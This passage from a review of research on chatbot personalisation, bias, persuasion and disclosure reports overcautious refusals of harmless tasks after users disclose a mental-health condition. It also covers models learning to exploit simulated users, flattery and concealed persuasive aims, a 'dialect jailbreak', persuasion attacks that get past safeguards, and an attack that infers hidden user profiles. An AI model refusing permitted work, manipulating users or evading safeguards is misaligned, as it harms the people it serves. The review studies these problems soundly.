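If 10,000 pairs include 120 stereotyped and 100 reversed ones, the net rate is (120 − 100)/10,000 = 0.2%, even though 1.2% of pairs looked stereotyped. In GPT-4o mini's answers, reversed pairs were only about a tenth as common as stereotyped ones, so chance explained few of the stereotyped pairs.

The study found no statistically significant difference in answer quality between genders or races, on measures including accuracy, completeness and clarity. In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs, although the paper is inconsistent about whether this figure includes the oldest of the six models, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate was highest in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the other models, it was below 1% on every task.

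Stereotype rates were also roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. This may be partly because ChatGPT's instructions said the written profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests.

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning and found that bias was 3 to 12 times smaller afterwards. When asked what 44:4 is, the early version of GPT-4o mini described it to "Melissa" as a ratio of adults to infants and to "Anthony" as a ratio used in genetic algorithms. The finished model answered both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. This kind of training may teach a model to agree with its users, but it also seems to make the model treat them more alike. Other changes made at the same stage may have contributed.

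The results for race are less certain than those for gender. The judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86 for gender, but at 0.67 for comparisons between Black and White users and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White users. All the messages were in English, and OpenAI was testing its own models on chats that outsiders can't see. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that because the method changes the name and keeps the message, it can't detect worse service for people who write differently or ask about different things.

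### When the model knows more than a name

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara gave models a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that all three models in that study (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) were significantly less accurate for users with limited English, less education or origins outside the United States. The models also withheld information from these users more often and were more likely to sound condescending. The correct answers were the same for everyone, so helpful personalisation can't explain the difference.

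In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations instead of biographies, because people rarely introduce themselves before asking a science question. They placed each of 8,011 conversations, from 1,396 people of known age, gender and ethnicity, before questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, had to answer yes or no, or name a salary.

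In some subjects, the answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half of the questions. This share doesn't measure the size of the differences, and with thousands of conversations per question, even a very small change in the probability of a "yes" can be statistically significant. For medicine and law, the researchers also chose questions on which each model was unsure, where answers change most easily. In the salary questions, the largest average gap was just over $400.

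The differences didn't all favour the same groups. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, but Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. Both were more likely to advise most non-White groups to see a doctor and less likely to advise older people to. They were also less likely to tell women they qualified for benefits whose rules don't mention gender.

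The paper's title attributes all this to how people talk, but the conversations also differed in subject. Some people may have stated their identity outright, and nearly all the Black participants came from Africa. Kearney and colleagues show that real chat history can change a factual answer, but not which part of the history causes the change.

### Dialect or declaration?

Haq and Saldías tried to separate the effect of how people write from the effect of what they say about themselves. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia and asked for one-sentence responses. In some versions, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he said nothing about himself but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singlish or standard English.

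Qwen always complied, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail to complete the sentence for a man who said he was Black than for one who said he was White. Gemma rarely failed when the instruction was in dialect. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and suggest that safety training teaches models to react to explicit identity words but not to dialect.

Their counts suggest that most of the improvement came from leaving out the biography rather than from using dialect. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals, and the other 1,705 were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. There were 630 evasions for the man who said he was Black, 116 for African American English and 95 for standard English with no biography. Only Singlish, with 16 evasions, did better than standard English. The dialect also appeared in just one invented line, which is a poor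 substitute for the way someone actually writes.

### A profile that makes the model less accurate

Memory systems routinely put a user's biography into the model's input, so the tests with invented biographies are more realistic than they look. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding, with and without a user profile. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns he will be promoted, and the model has to say what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy, regardless of who the user is.

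The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles, one describing a person with money, connections and opportunities and the other a person without them. Human reviewers had removed any question whose answer might reasonably depend on someone's background. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
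|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

Eleven of the 15 models scored significantly differently with either kind of user profile than with none, and ten of those eleven scored worse. Six models did significantly worse for disadvantaged users than for advantaged ones, by 1.3 to 5.2 points, while Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users. Only 33 questions remained in the test, so each was worth about three points, and Claude's 2.7-point gap between the two groups equals slightly less than one question.

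Giving Claude any user profile worsened its answers far more than changing whose profile it was. On this test, withholding the profile would have helped both advantaged and disadvantaged users, and disadvantaged users most. This counts against Gârbacea's claim that personalisation can help some people without making anyone else worse off, at least while models use profiles this badly.

### Equal access, different tone

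Two people may get equally accurate answers in different tones. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of eight kinds of user, who differed in age, gender and whether they were immigrants. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used words such as "might" and "perhaps" more often with young American-born men than with older American-born women. The difference was medium-sized (0.5 standard deviations), which amounts to one extra such word every two or three replies. Llama's advice was less positive in tone for older immigrant women than for young immigrant men.

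This is weak evidence. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used only 30 requests and compared every pair of identities on four measures for both models, for a total of 224 comparisons. About 11 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold, and the researchers did not correct for this. They describe the results as exploratory. The version of GPT-4 they tested was already nearly two years old.

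### When the answer should change

Refusing someone's harmless request is a clearer disadvantage than a hesitant tone. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave 176 harmless tasks to agents, which are models that can use tools. Some prompts began with a biography about a job and hobbies, and others added to it the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The table shows how often three of the models refused.

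| Model | No biography | Ordinary biography | With the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus, the ordinary biography added 18 refusals out of 176, and the disclosure added another 14. Yildirim calls the effects of disclosure modest, and not all of them remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. The refusal rates are also much higher than in everyday use, because each task was a harmless version of a harmful one.

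The models may have reacted to a stigma, treated the disclosure as a sign that the person needed protection, or responded to a keyword. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. But protection would be hard to defend as a reason for refusing a harmless task, since the refusal doesn't protect anyone.

In other situations, ignoring such a disclosure would be dangerous. Ordinary advice about diet and exercise can harm someone with an eating disorder. In *Safer for Whom*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three recent open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B. They sent each question alone and with 16 short biographies that varied race, gender and body size. Most biographies also indicated an eating disorder.

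An LLM judge rated each answer on seven kinds of risk, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. The safety score is the share of the 14 possible points, so an answer with five low ratings, one medium and one high scores 11/14, or 79%. Openly stating the disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 percentage points. High-risk answers were about twice as common without any biography, even though the questions' wording often hinted at the problem.

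Race, gender and especially body size also changed how safe the answers were. The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women, which would leave other people with less protection. But the judge also saw the biographies, so some of the difference could come from the judge's assumptions about who is at risk.

The two studies make it hard to apply a rule that safety must be the same for everyone. The same words can be safe for one person and harmful to another, so equal protection sometimes requires different answers. An assistant that deleted every personal detail would treat all users alike but serve vulnerable users worse.

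### Why the estimates range from 0.1% to over 50%

The most extreme figures measure different things. Eloundou and colleagues' 0.1% is the net share of answer pairs that carry a harmful stereotype, averaged over the questions people happened to ask. Kearney and colleagues' 50% is the share of selected questions with any detectable difference. Both could be true of the same model. If 1% of requests give a model an opportunity to stereotype, and it does so in 10% of those, the overall rate is 0.1%.

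How a prompt signals the user's identity also matters. A first name is an unreliable sign of background, and most requests give the model no reason to use it, whereas a biography states the background outright and can look like an instruction to take it into account. In Fang and colleagues' test and in Yildirim's, some models performed worse with almost any biography, so researchers need to compare results with those for an ordinary biography before attributing the decline to a particular identity.

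The task determines which kinds of unfairness can appear. Multiple-choice tests can reveal lost accuracy but not stereotypes in a story. Neither multiple-choice tests nor stories would reveal that a list of suggestions leaves out consulting when the user is a woman. PRISK's attribute exclusion rate was designed to find such omissions.

These studies used different tests on different models, so they can't establish whether the problem is disappearing as models improve. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst in OpenAI's study and reinforcement learning reduced bias, which suggests progress. But the eating-disorder results come from models released in 2026, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Fang and colleagues' test without a profile, lost 11 to 14 points when given one. Repeating the same test on each new version of an assistant could establish a trend.

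Real chats show what happens in practice, but users' identities vary along with their topics, writing style and much else, so the effect of identity is hard to separate. Testers can isolate one attribute by using artificial biographies, though these may exaggerate its effect. A better test would take real memory profiles from consenting users, change one attribute in each and replay those users' own requests.

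### The same answer can affect people differently

All these tests compare answers, but people can react differently to the same answer. Suppose an assistant recommends an overpriced insurance policy, in identical words, to 1,000 people who know little about insurance and 1,000 who know a lot. If 300 of the first group and 100 of the second buy it, the answers pass any counterfactual test, but the first group suffers three times as much harm.

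Unequal influence can be fair. People who know less about a subject have more to learn, so good evidence should change their views more. Unequal influence becomes unfair when it serves the operator and harms users, because the harm then falls mainly on those least able to spot it. Evidence about who is easiest to influence is still limited. Less experienced investors changed their rankings more often in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the differences between countries that Akbulut and colleagues found don't isolate the effect of the AI.

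To find such a gap, researchers would need to compare the model's effect in one group with its effect in another, which takes a large sample. If the two groups are the same size, researchers need four times as many participants to measure the difference between the effects as precisely as the overall effect.

Treating all users alike may also be the wrong remedy. A good human adviser takes more care with a frightened client, for example by comparing several policies before recommending one. An assistant could do the same for Dana, but it would have to recognise that she was frightened, and the same information could be used to exploit her. It would also have to take more care without refusing to help.

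### Removing identity before answering

If irrelevant details make answers worse, one remedy is to remove them first. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, do this in three stages:

1. Software finds words in the request that state the user's age, gender, race, religion, education or job. A language model then decides whether each one is needed to answer the question.
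2. A model rewrites the request without the irrelevant ones and answers that version.
3. If the developer wants personalisation, a model adapts the style of the answer to the user. A final check compares the two versions, and the neutral one goes out if the meaning has changed.

The method builds on an experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time whatever identity the user had stated, while the accuracy of the model's own answers varied by up to 3.8%. The model seemed to have the same knowledge for every user but to use it less well for some.

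To measure unevenness, Zhang and colleagues take the average distance of each identity's score from the overall mean:

personalisation bias = (1/*n*) Σ |*sᵢ* − *s̄*|

Here *sᵢ* is the score for identity *i*, *s̄* is the mean and *n* is the number of identities. If three kinds of user get correct answers 78%, 80% and 82% of the time, the mean is 80% and the bias is (2 + 0 + 2)/3, or about 1.3 points. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 with 18 identities, in percentage points.

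| Test | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore identity | Identity removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| General knowledge | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Removing identity from the prompts reduced this bias by an average of 77% across the three models tested. Telling the model to ignore identity was unreliable and sometimes made the bias worse. The bias was already small, though, usually below two points, and a large reduction was almost guaranteed because the 18 prompts are nearly identical once the identity is removed. The more informative result is that removing identity didn't reduce accuracy. Llama answered 80.5% of the questions about misconceptions correctly after identity was removed, and 80.3% when the prompts had never mentioned an identity.

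The method's safety depends on its first stage, which rewrites the question. In a sample of 500 rewritten questions, people agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites. In one of the errors, the system removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. That mistake is harmless, but removing a mention of pregnancy or an eating disorder from a question about diet would be harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested only identities that users state outright. Deleting words can't help someone whose dialect, spelling or choice of topic reveals the same information.

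Developers could instead train the model to ignore irrelevant details. Fang and colleagues did this with 500 examples that rewarded correct answers unaffected by the user's profile. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users, and accuracy on the emotional test rose from 53.3% to 63.7%. However, the model's instruction-following score fell from 59.5% to 55.4%.

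Both remedies, like withholding the profile, work better for factual questions than for advice. When Dana asks about the loan to her cousin, it is hard to say whether her fear of redundancy is relevant. Her fear is a good reason for caution if her job is at risk, but not if the assistant is only assuming that anxious people on low incomes should never take a chance.

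## Does telling users about personalisation and influence protect them?

An assistant can't leave out Dana's rent and job when she asks whether she can afford a loan, but it can tell her how it uses such facts and let her judge the answer. A notice could cover four things.

| What Dana learns | Example | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker is an AI | "You are chatting with an AI" | What it is trying to achieve |
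| The answer is personalised | "This answer is tailored to you" | How it would read otherwise |
| Which data shaped it | "Based on your salary and rent" | What else the model inferred |
| Whose interest the system serves | "We earn commission on this policy" | Whether another policy is better |

### Knowing that it is an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label saying that an expert AI model wrote the message, another saw a label saying that a human policy expert wrote it, and a third saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The labels made no significant difference to this shift, to how accurate people found the message or to whether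 they would share it, although 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether an AI label makes a chatbot less persuasive. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice, while another saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. Support for the policies rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.06 points (90% interval −1.97 to 2.08), so any protection from the label was probably below two points.

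Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. This can't explain Gallegos and colleagues' earlier result, because only 31% of the people who read their unlabelled message thought an AI had written it. Their label did inform people, but the message was just as persuasive with it. Knowing who wrote an argument doesn't show what is wrong with it. Their label also described the model as an expert, which may have offset any distrust.

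Labels can change what people think of a source without changing what they do, so a fall in trust is poor evidence that a label has protected anyone. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, cite earlier studies in which reminders that a text was AI-generated lowered trust. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it carried an AI label, but relied on it just as much.

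### Knowing that it is tailored

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on real political advertisements from Facebook. In three experiments with 432 to 669 people each, participants rated five advertisements that didn't match their level of openness and ten that did. Half of the matching advertisements came with a warning. In two of the experiments, the warning said that the advertisement appeared to use a style tailored to the reader.

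People rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. Each experiment had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in the ratings, so small samples don't explain the result. The researchers measured how persuasive people found the advertisements but didn't test whether anyone changed their mind.

There is much less evidence about telling users which data shaped an answer. Rahman and colleagues' participants noticed the personal facts in the AI's replies and still moved towards its ranking, but naming those facts was part of the persuasion, so the study didn't test a neutral notice. A real notice such as "Based on your fear of redundancy" could make Dana more cautious, but it could also persuade her by making the advice sound more relevant.

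### Knowing what the system is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group both the AI label and quoted instructions from the chatbot's prompt. These included the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and an order to conceal its aim. The average shift in this group was 6.3 points, about half that in the other groups. On seven-point scales, people who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative than people who saw only the AI label, and reported 0.49 points more counterarguing. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

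The experiment can't show which part of the card made the difference. Much of the effect may come from learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its aim, and a more open operator would have no such instruction to disclose. The effect might also fade as people got used to these notices. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have refused to talk to the chatbot at all.

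A general warning may do less than a specific one. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI offered biased autocomplete suggestions. Their views moved towards the AI's position, and most didn't notice the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had warned people about the bias before or after the task and "nothing helped". People who are told only that an AI is biased don't learn how far to correct for it. People may also find it harder to distance themselves from a view once they have written it down, so the results for autocomplete may not carry over to a chat.

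### Why awareness may fail

Suppose the assistant recommends redundancy insurance to Dana and says that it chose its argument for the policy because she fears for her job. To judge the policy, she needs to know what it excludes, how often it pays out and whether three months' savings would serve her better. This disclosure gives her a reason to look for these facts but doesn't supply them. If she can't find a counterargument, she may reasonably accept the assistant's argument.

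She could also discount the advice too much. A disclosure that makes people resist persuasion may make them resist good arguments along with bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far people's views moved, which doesn't show whether they ended up with better-founded views.

Having the AI explain itself doesn't necessarily help either. Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw its explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Afterwards, everyone learned whether they had been right.

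None of the explanations made people's decisions more accurate. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance occurred when the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, but they made people slower to decide. All the explanations argued for the AI's own prediction, so they gave people little help in finding its mistakes.

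### What users recognise

Users would depend less on notices if they could spot manipulation themselves. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 chatbot users aged 18 to 29 about 11 situations. Each situation came with one manipulative reply and one neutral reply, and the interviewer asked whether either felt manipulative or deceptive.

Of the 34 participants, 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations, but only 19 noticed needless length and 17 noticed excessive flattery. Participants tended to miss behaviour they regarded as normal for a chatbot. Their self-rated understanding of AI had no clear relationship with how much they recognised.

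Shi and colleagues report that participants recognised the patterns in 82.9% of cases, but also that they recognised an average of about 7.5 out of 11 patterns, or 68%. The higher figure may include people who recognised a pattern only after the interviewer had explained it. Recognition is probably lower than either figure in ordinary use, where nobody asks users to look for manipulation or shows them a neutral reply.

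People preferred the manipulative reply in 18.4% of cases even after recognising the manipulation. One of 31 did so for product recommendations, compared with eight of 25 for flattery. One participant didn't entirely believe an inflated estimate of a user's IQ but still wanted a definite number. Labelling flattery might therefore inform people without deterring them.

### What the controls show and what they leave out

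Users can also try to limit the information the system has about them. Survey instructions in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) describe ChatGPT's main controls as of September 2025. OpenAI's help page on advertising also describes Temporary Chat.

| Control | What it lets the user do | What it doesn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| "Manage memories" | Read, edit and delete stored notes | Which notes affected a particular answer |
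| Personalisation switch | Turn memory off | How earlier answers would have differed |
| Custom instructions | State facts and preferences directly | What else the model has inferred |
| Temporary Chat | Ask a question without using memory | What the model infers from the question itself |

These controls help users correct mistakes they can see. If the system has a note that Dana believes premium bonds always beat savings accounts, she can delete it. But she has to know that the list of notes exists, and the same survey asked ChatGPT users whether they knew about it. Deleting the note may not be enough if the system can still search the conversation it came from.

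According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT stores some memories because users ask it to and others because it classifies the information as useful. Its rules forbid it to store sensitive data, such as race, religion or health, unless the user explicitly asks. This doesn't stop the model from inferring someone's politics from their messages, which Jain and colleagues found models could do. Such an inference may affect the answer without appearing in the user's list of saved memories. Some personalisation systems also represent users as embeddings, which users couldn't interpret even if they could open them.

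EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used copies donated by users to examine ChatGPT's memory. But a copy doesn't show how the model used the data. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted transparency and detailed control at every stage, from collecting information to using it.

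Showing people more of a model's workings can also raise their trust without making the system safer. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025) presents an interface for people who design their own chatbots. It uses a model's internal activity to predict the personality that their instructions will produce. People misjudged 11 of 15 traits, so accurate predictions could have taught them something. The interface increased their trust, but that is a benefit only if its predictions are accurate and help people choose better instructions.

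### What an auditor can recover from behaviour

Outsiders can learn something about a hidden profile by watching what the system does. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, developed a method called UMPeek that sees only an agent's replies and visible actions:

1. It makes an ordinary request that leaves some choice open, such as asking for a restaurant without mentioning diet.
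2. If the agent picks vegetarian restaurants, UMPeek forms the hypothesis that the user is vegetarian.
3. It repeats the request to see whether the choice recurs.
4. It switches to another task, such as arranging catering, where the same hypothesis predicts a vegetarian menu.
5. It keeps the hypothesis if the evidence supports it and nothing contradicts it.

Li and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

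F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an auditor makes ten claims, six of which are correct, and the profile holds 12 facts, precision is 0.60, recall is 0.50 and F1 is about 0.55. UMPeek scored 0.619 across four benchmarks and three memory systems, compared with 0.100 for the best existing method. Choosing each question based on earlier answers made a large difference. In a smaller comparison, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many questions scored 0.281.

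Li and colleagues also tested memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, using invented users and at most three requests. For each service, they selected 20 facts that they had confirmed were stored, and UMPeek recovered half of them on average. When asked about lesser-known places in Iceland, one agent suggested spots suited to photography, and UMPeek correctly inferred that the user was interested in travel photography.

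The researchers present UMPeek as a privacy attack that could be used, for instance, by a business that deals with someone's agent. An auditor with the user's permission could use the same approach to check whether deleting a memory really changes the agent's behaviour. But half of UMPeek's claims about the commercial services were wrong, so its output could prompt an investigation but wouldn't prove what a company holds. It also can't detect a fact that never affects a visible choice. The researchers didn't test the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps.

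### Stronger disclosures

Stating the system's goal has the best direct evidence of protecting users, although it comes from a single experiment on political persuasion. The notice depends on the operator reporting that goal accurately, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They also point out that disclosure may make the public think less of governments and other institutions that use chatbots to inform people. Sometimes there is no goal to disclose. Williams and colleagues' models learned to exploit 2% of simulated users without anyone instructing them to.

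An assistant could also show the unpersonalised answer beside the personalised one. Dana would see which suggestions her profile had removed, and could choose between the answers without guessing what the system knew. Nobody appears to have tested whether this protects users of a personalised assistant, but one of Shi and colleagues' interviews suggests it might. The participant found it heart-warming when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. After reading the neutral reply, which recommended seeing a healthcare provider, the participant felt deceived by the first reply.

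The comparison is technically possible. One of the privacy defences that Li and colleagues tested already compares an agent's choice with the one it would make without personalisation. The defence withholds choices that would reveal information about the user, which also makes the agent less useful, but an assistant could show the user both choices. The main difficulty is that Dana might blame her profile for a chance difference, unless the system compared several personalised answers with several unpersonalised ones.

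Researchers have partly tested whether opposing arguments protect users. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, a second conversation that rebutted false claims reduced belief in a conspiracy theory to below its starting level. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, tailoring worked even though everyone could read a case against each drug company and the AI regularly reminded people that the decision was theirs. Because everyone had the opposing cases, the experiment can't show how much further people would have moved without them. A general case against a company may be less useful than a reply to the argument the AI has just made. If the operator's own model writes that reply, someone would need to check that its objections aren't weak.

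### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. It also covers marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes, emotion recognition, and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

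None of these duties requires a chatbot to disclose that an answer is personalised, which memories shaped it or whose interest it serves. The rule on emotion recognition comes closest, but the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The rule would probably apply to a headset that infers someone's emotions from their heart rate, but not to a chatbot that infers Dana's anxiety from what she types.

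EU rules on political advertising go further. They require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data, to explain the main criteria for targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose these rules as a model for persuasive AI, but the rules don't govern chatbots. An insurer's chatbot that tells Dana it is an AI has met its duty under Article 50 to identify itself, even if its instructions are to sell her a policy.

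## How do trustworthiness evaluations and safety rules treat these issues?

Article 50 doesn't stop a chatbot from manipulating its users, so further protection has to come from tests researchers run on models, rules developers set for themselves, or other parts of EU law.

### Three general benchmarks

*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three kinds of robustness. *TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) named eight dimensions of trustworthiness but tested 16 models on only six. It left out transparency and accountability, which are difficult to benchmark according to the project's website, *A Comprehensive Study of Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced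 TrustGen, which generates new test cases because fixed ones can't keep up with new models.

| Issue | DecodingTrust | TrustLLM | TrustGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Predicting people's incomes; a separate test of agreement with stereotypes | Stereotypes, disparagement and preference | Stereotypes, disparagement and preference |
| Sycophancy | No perspective of its own | Part of truthfulness | Part of truthfulness |
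| Persuasion | No perspective of its own | No task | A way for users to get past a model's safeguards |
| Transparency | No perspective of its own | Named as a principle but not tested | No separate set of tests |

TrustGen's persuasion test measures whether a user can talk a model into complying with a harmful request. In this attack, one of 15 methods, a language model rewrites the request to make it more convincing. The score is how often the tested model refuses. Unlike the experiments on users, the test does not measure whether the model can talk a user such as Dana into something.

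Sycophancy fits under truthfulness when a user has made a factual mistake. TrustLLM reports that the less sycophantic models were also better at finding errors in what users told them. One of its two sycophancy tasks uses 120 pairs of opposite opinions and measures how much a model's answers change, with less change counting as better. But sycophancy doesn't always involve a factual error. If an assistant tells a user that she did nothing wrong in an argument with her cousin, it may not have said anything a fact-checker could mark as false.

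The stereotype tests mostly check how models respond to stated stereotypes. For DecodingTrust, Wang and colleagues wrote statements about 24 demographic groups on 16 topics, such as leadership and drug dealing, and recorded how often models agreed. Among the 2023 models tested in TrustLLM, agreement ranged from 0.5% for the best to nearly 60% for the worst. A model that rejects every such statement could still leave consulting out of the side jobs it suggests to women, an omission found in the PRISK case study.

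Two of TrustLLM's scoring rules are awkward for a personal assistant. In the preference task, a model scores well by refusing to choose between options, but someone who asks for a recommendation usually wants one. The salary task's score is a p-value, and higher is better. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. Suppose a model predicts a high salary for 60% of men and 50% of women. With 100 people in each group, the p-value is about 0.16. With 400 in each, the same gap gives about 0.005, so the model looks much less fair although its behaviour hasn't changed.

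Neither DecodingTrust nor TrustLLM tests whether a model can explain its answers, as *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) points out. A good score on either therefore doesn't show whether users can find out why they got a particular answer.

### A prompt with no user behind it

One item in DecodingTrust describes a 19-year-old white American woman who finished high school, has never married and works 24 hours a week in the private sector. The model has to predict whether she earns over $50,000 a year. The details come from Adult, a standard dataset for fairness research, and Wang and colleagues used 200 people from it in each test.

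They scored the predictions with two measures. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the shares of two groups for whom the model predicts a high income:

*M*<sub>dpd</sub> = |P(high income predicted | man) − P(high income predicted | woman)|

If a model predicts a high income for 50 of 100 men and 29 of 100 women, its demographic parity difference is 0.21. GPT-4 also scored 0.21 on a test set in which equal shares of men and women earned over $50,000. The equalised odds difference takes people's actual incomes into account. It is the larger of two gaps between men and women in the rate of high-income predictions, one among people who earned over $50,000 and the other among everyone else. GPT-4 scored 0.26 on this measure.

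The two measures can conflict. In another test set, the real share of high earners was 50 percentage points higher among men, so a perfect predictor would have had a parity difference of 0.50 and an equalised odds difference of zero. GPT-4 scored 0.71 and 0.95. After the researchers added 32 balanced examples to the prompt, its scores fell to 0.30 and 0.13. Its parity difference was now lower, and so nominally fairer, than a perfect predictor's, although its accuracy had fallen from 85.5% to 75.0%.

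These measures test third-person fairness, and they are useful for a bank that uses a model to assess loan applicants. But the 19-year-old isn't talking to the model, so she has no history with it, it can't persuade her, and she doesn't receive an answer that could be better or worse than someone else's.

Suppose Dana asks an assistant what salary she should request in a new job. A tester could measure the effect of memory by comparing the answers with and without her stored profile. They could measure influence by asking her before and after the conversation what she thinks she is worth, and unequal service by changing one attribute in the profile. Rewording the original test item can't measure any of these effects, because the item includes no stored history, no person whose opinion could change and no second user for comparison.

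DecodingTrust's privacy tests are a little more relevant to these issues. Wang and colleagues gave models personal information early in a conversation and checked whether they later revealed it. The tests didn't check how models used the information, so a model could pass by keeping a user's salary secret and still use it to recommend that she ask for less pay.

Memory also limits how long a test result stays valid. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that modify themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should retest such systems after successive updates, including changes to memory. Most chatbots don't rewrite their own improvement process, but the argument also applies to an assistant that has saved a year of notes about Dana since its developer last tested it.

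### Do fairness scores hold up in conversation?

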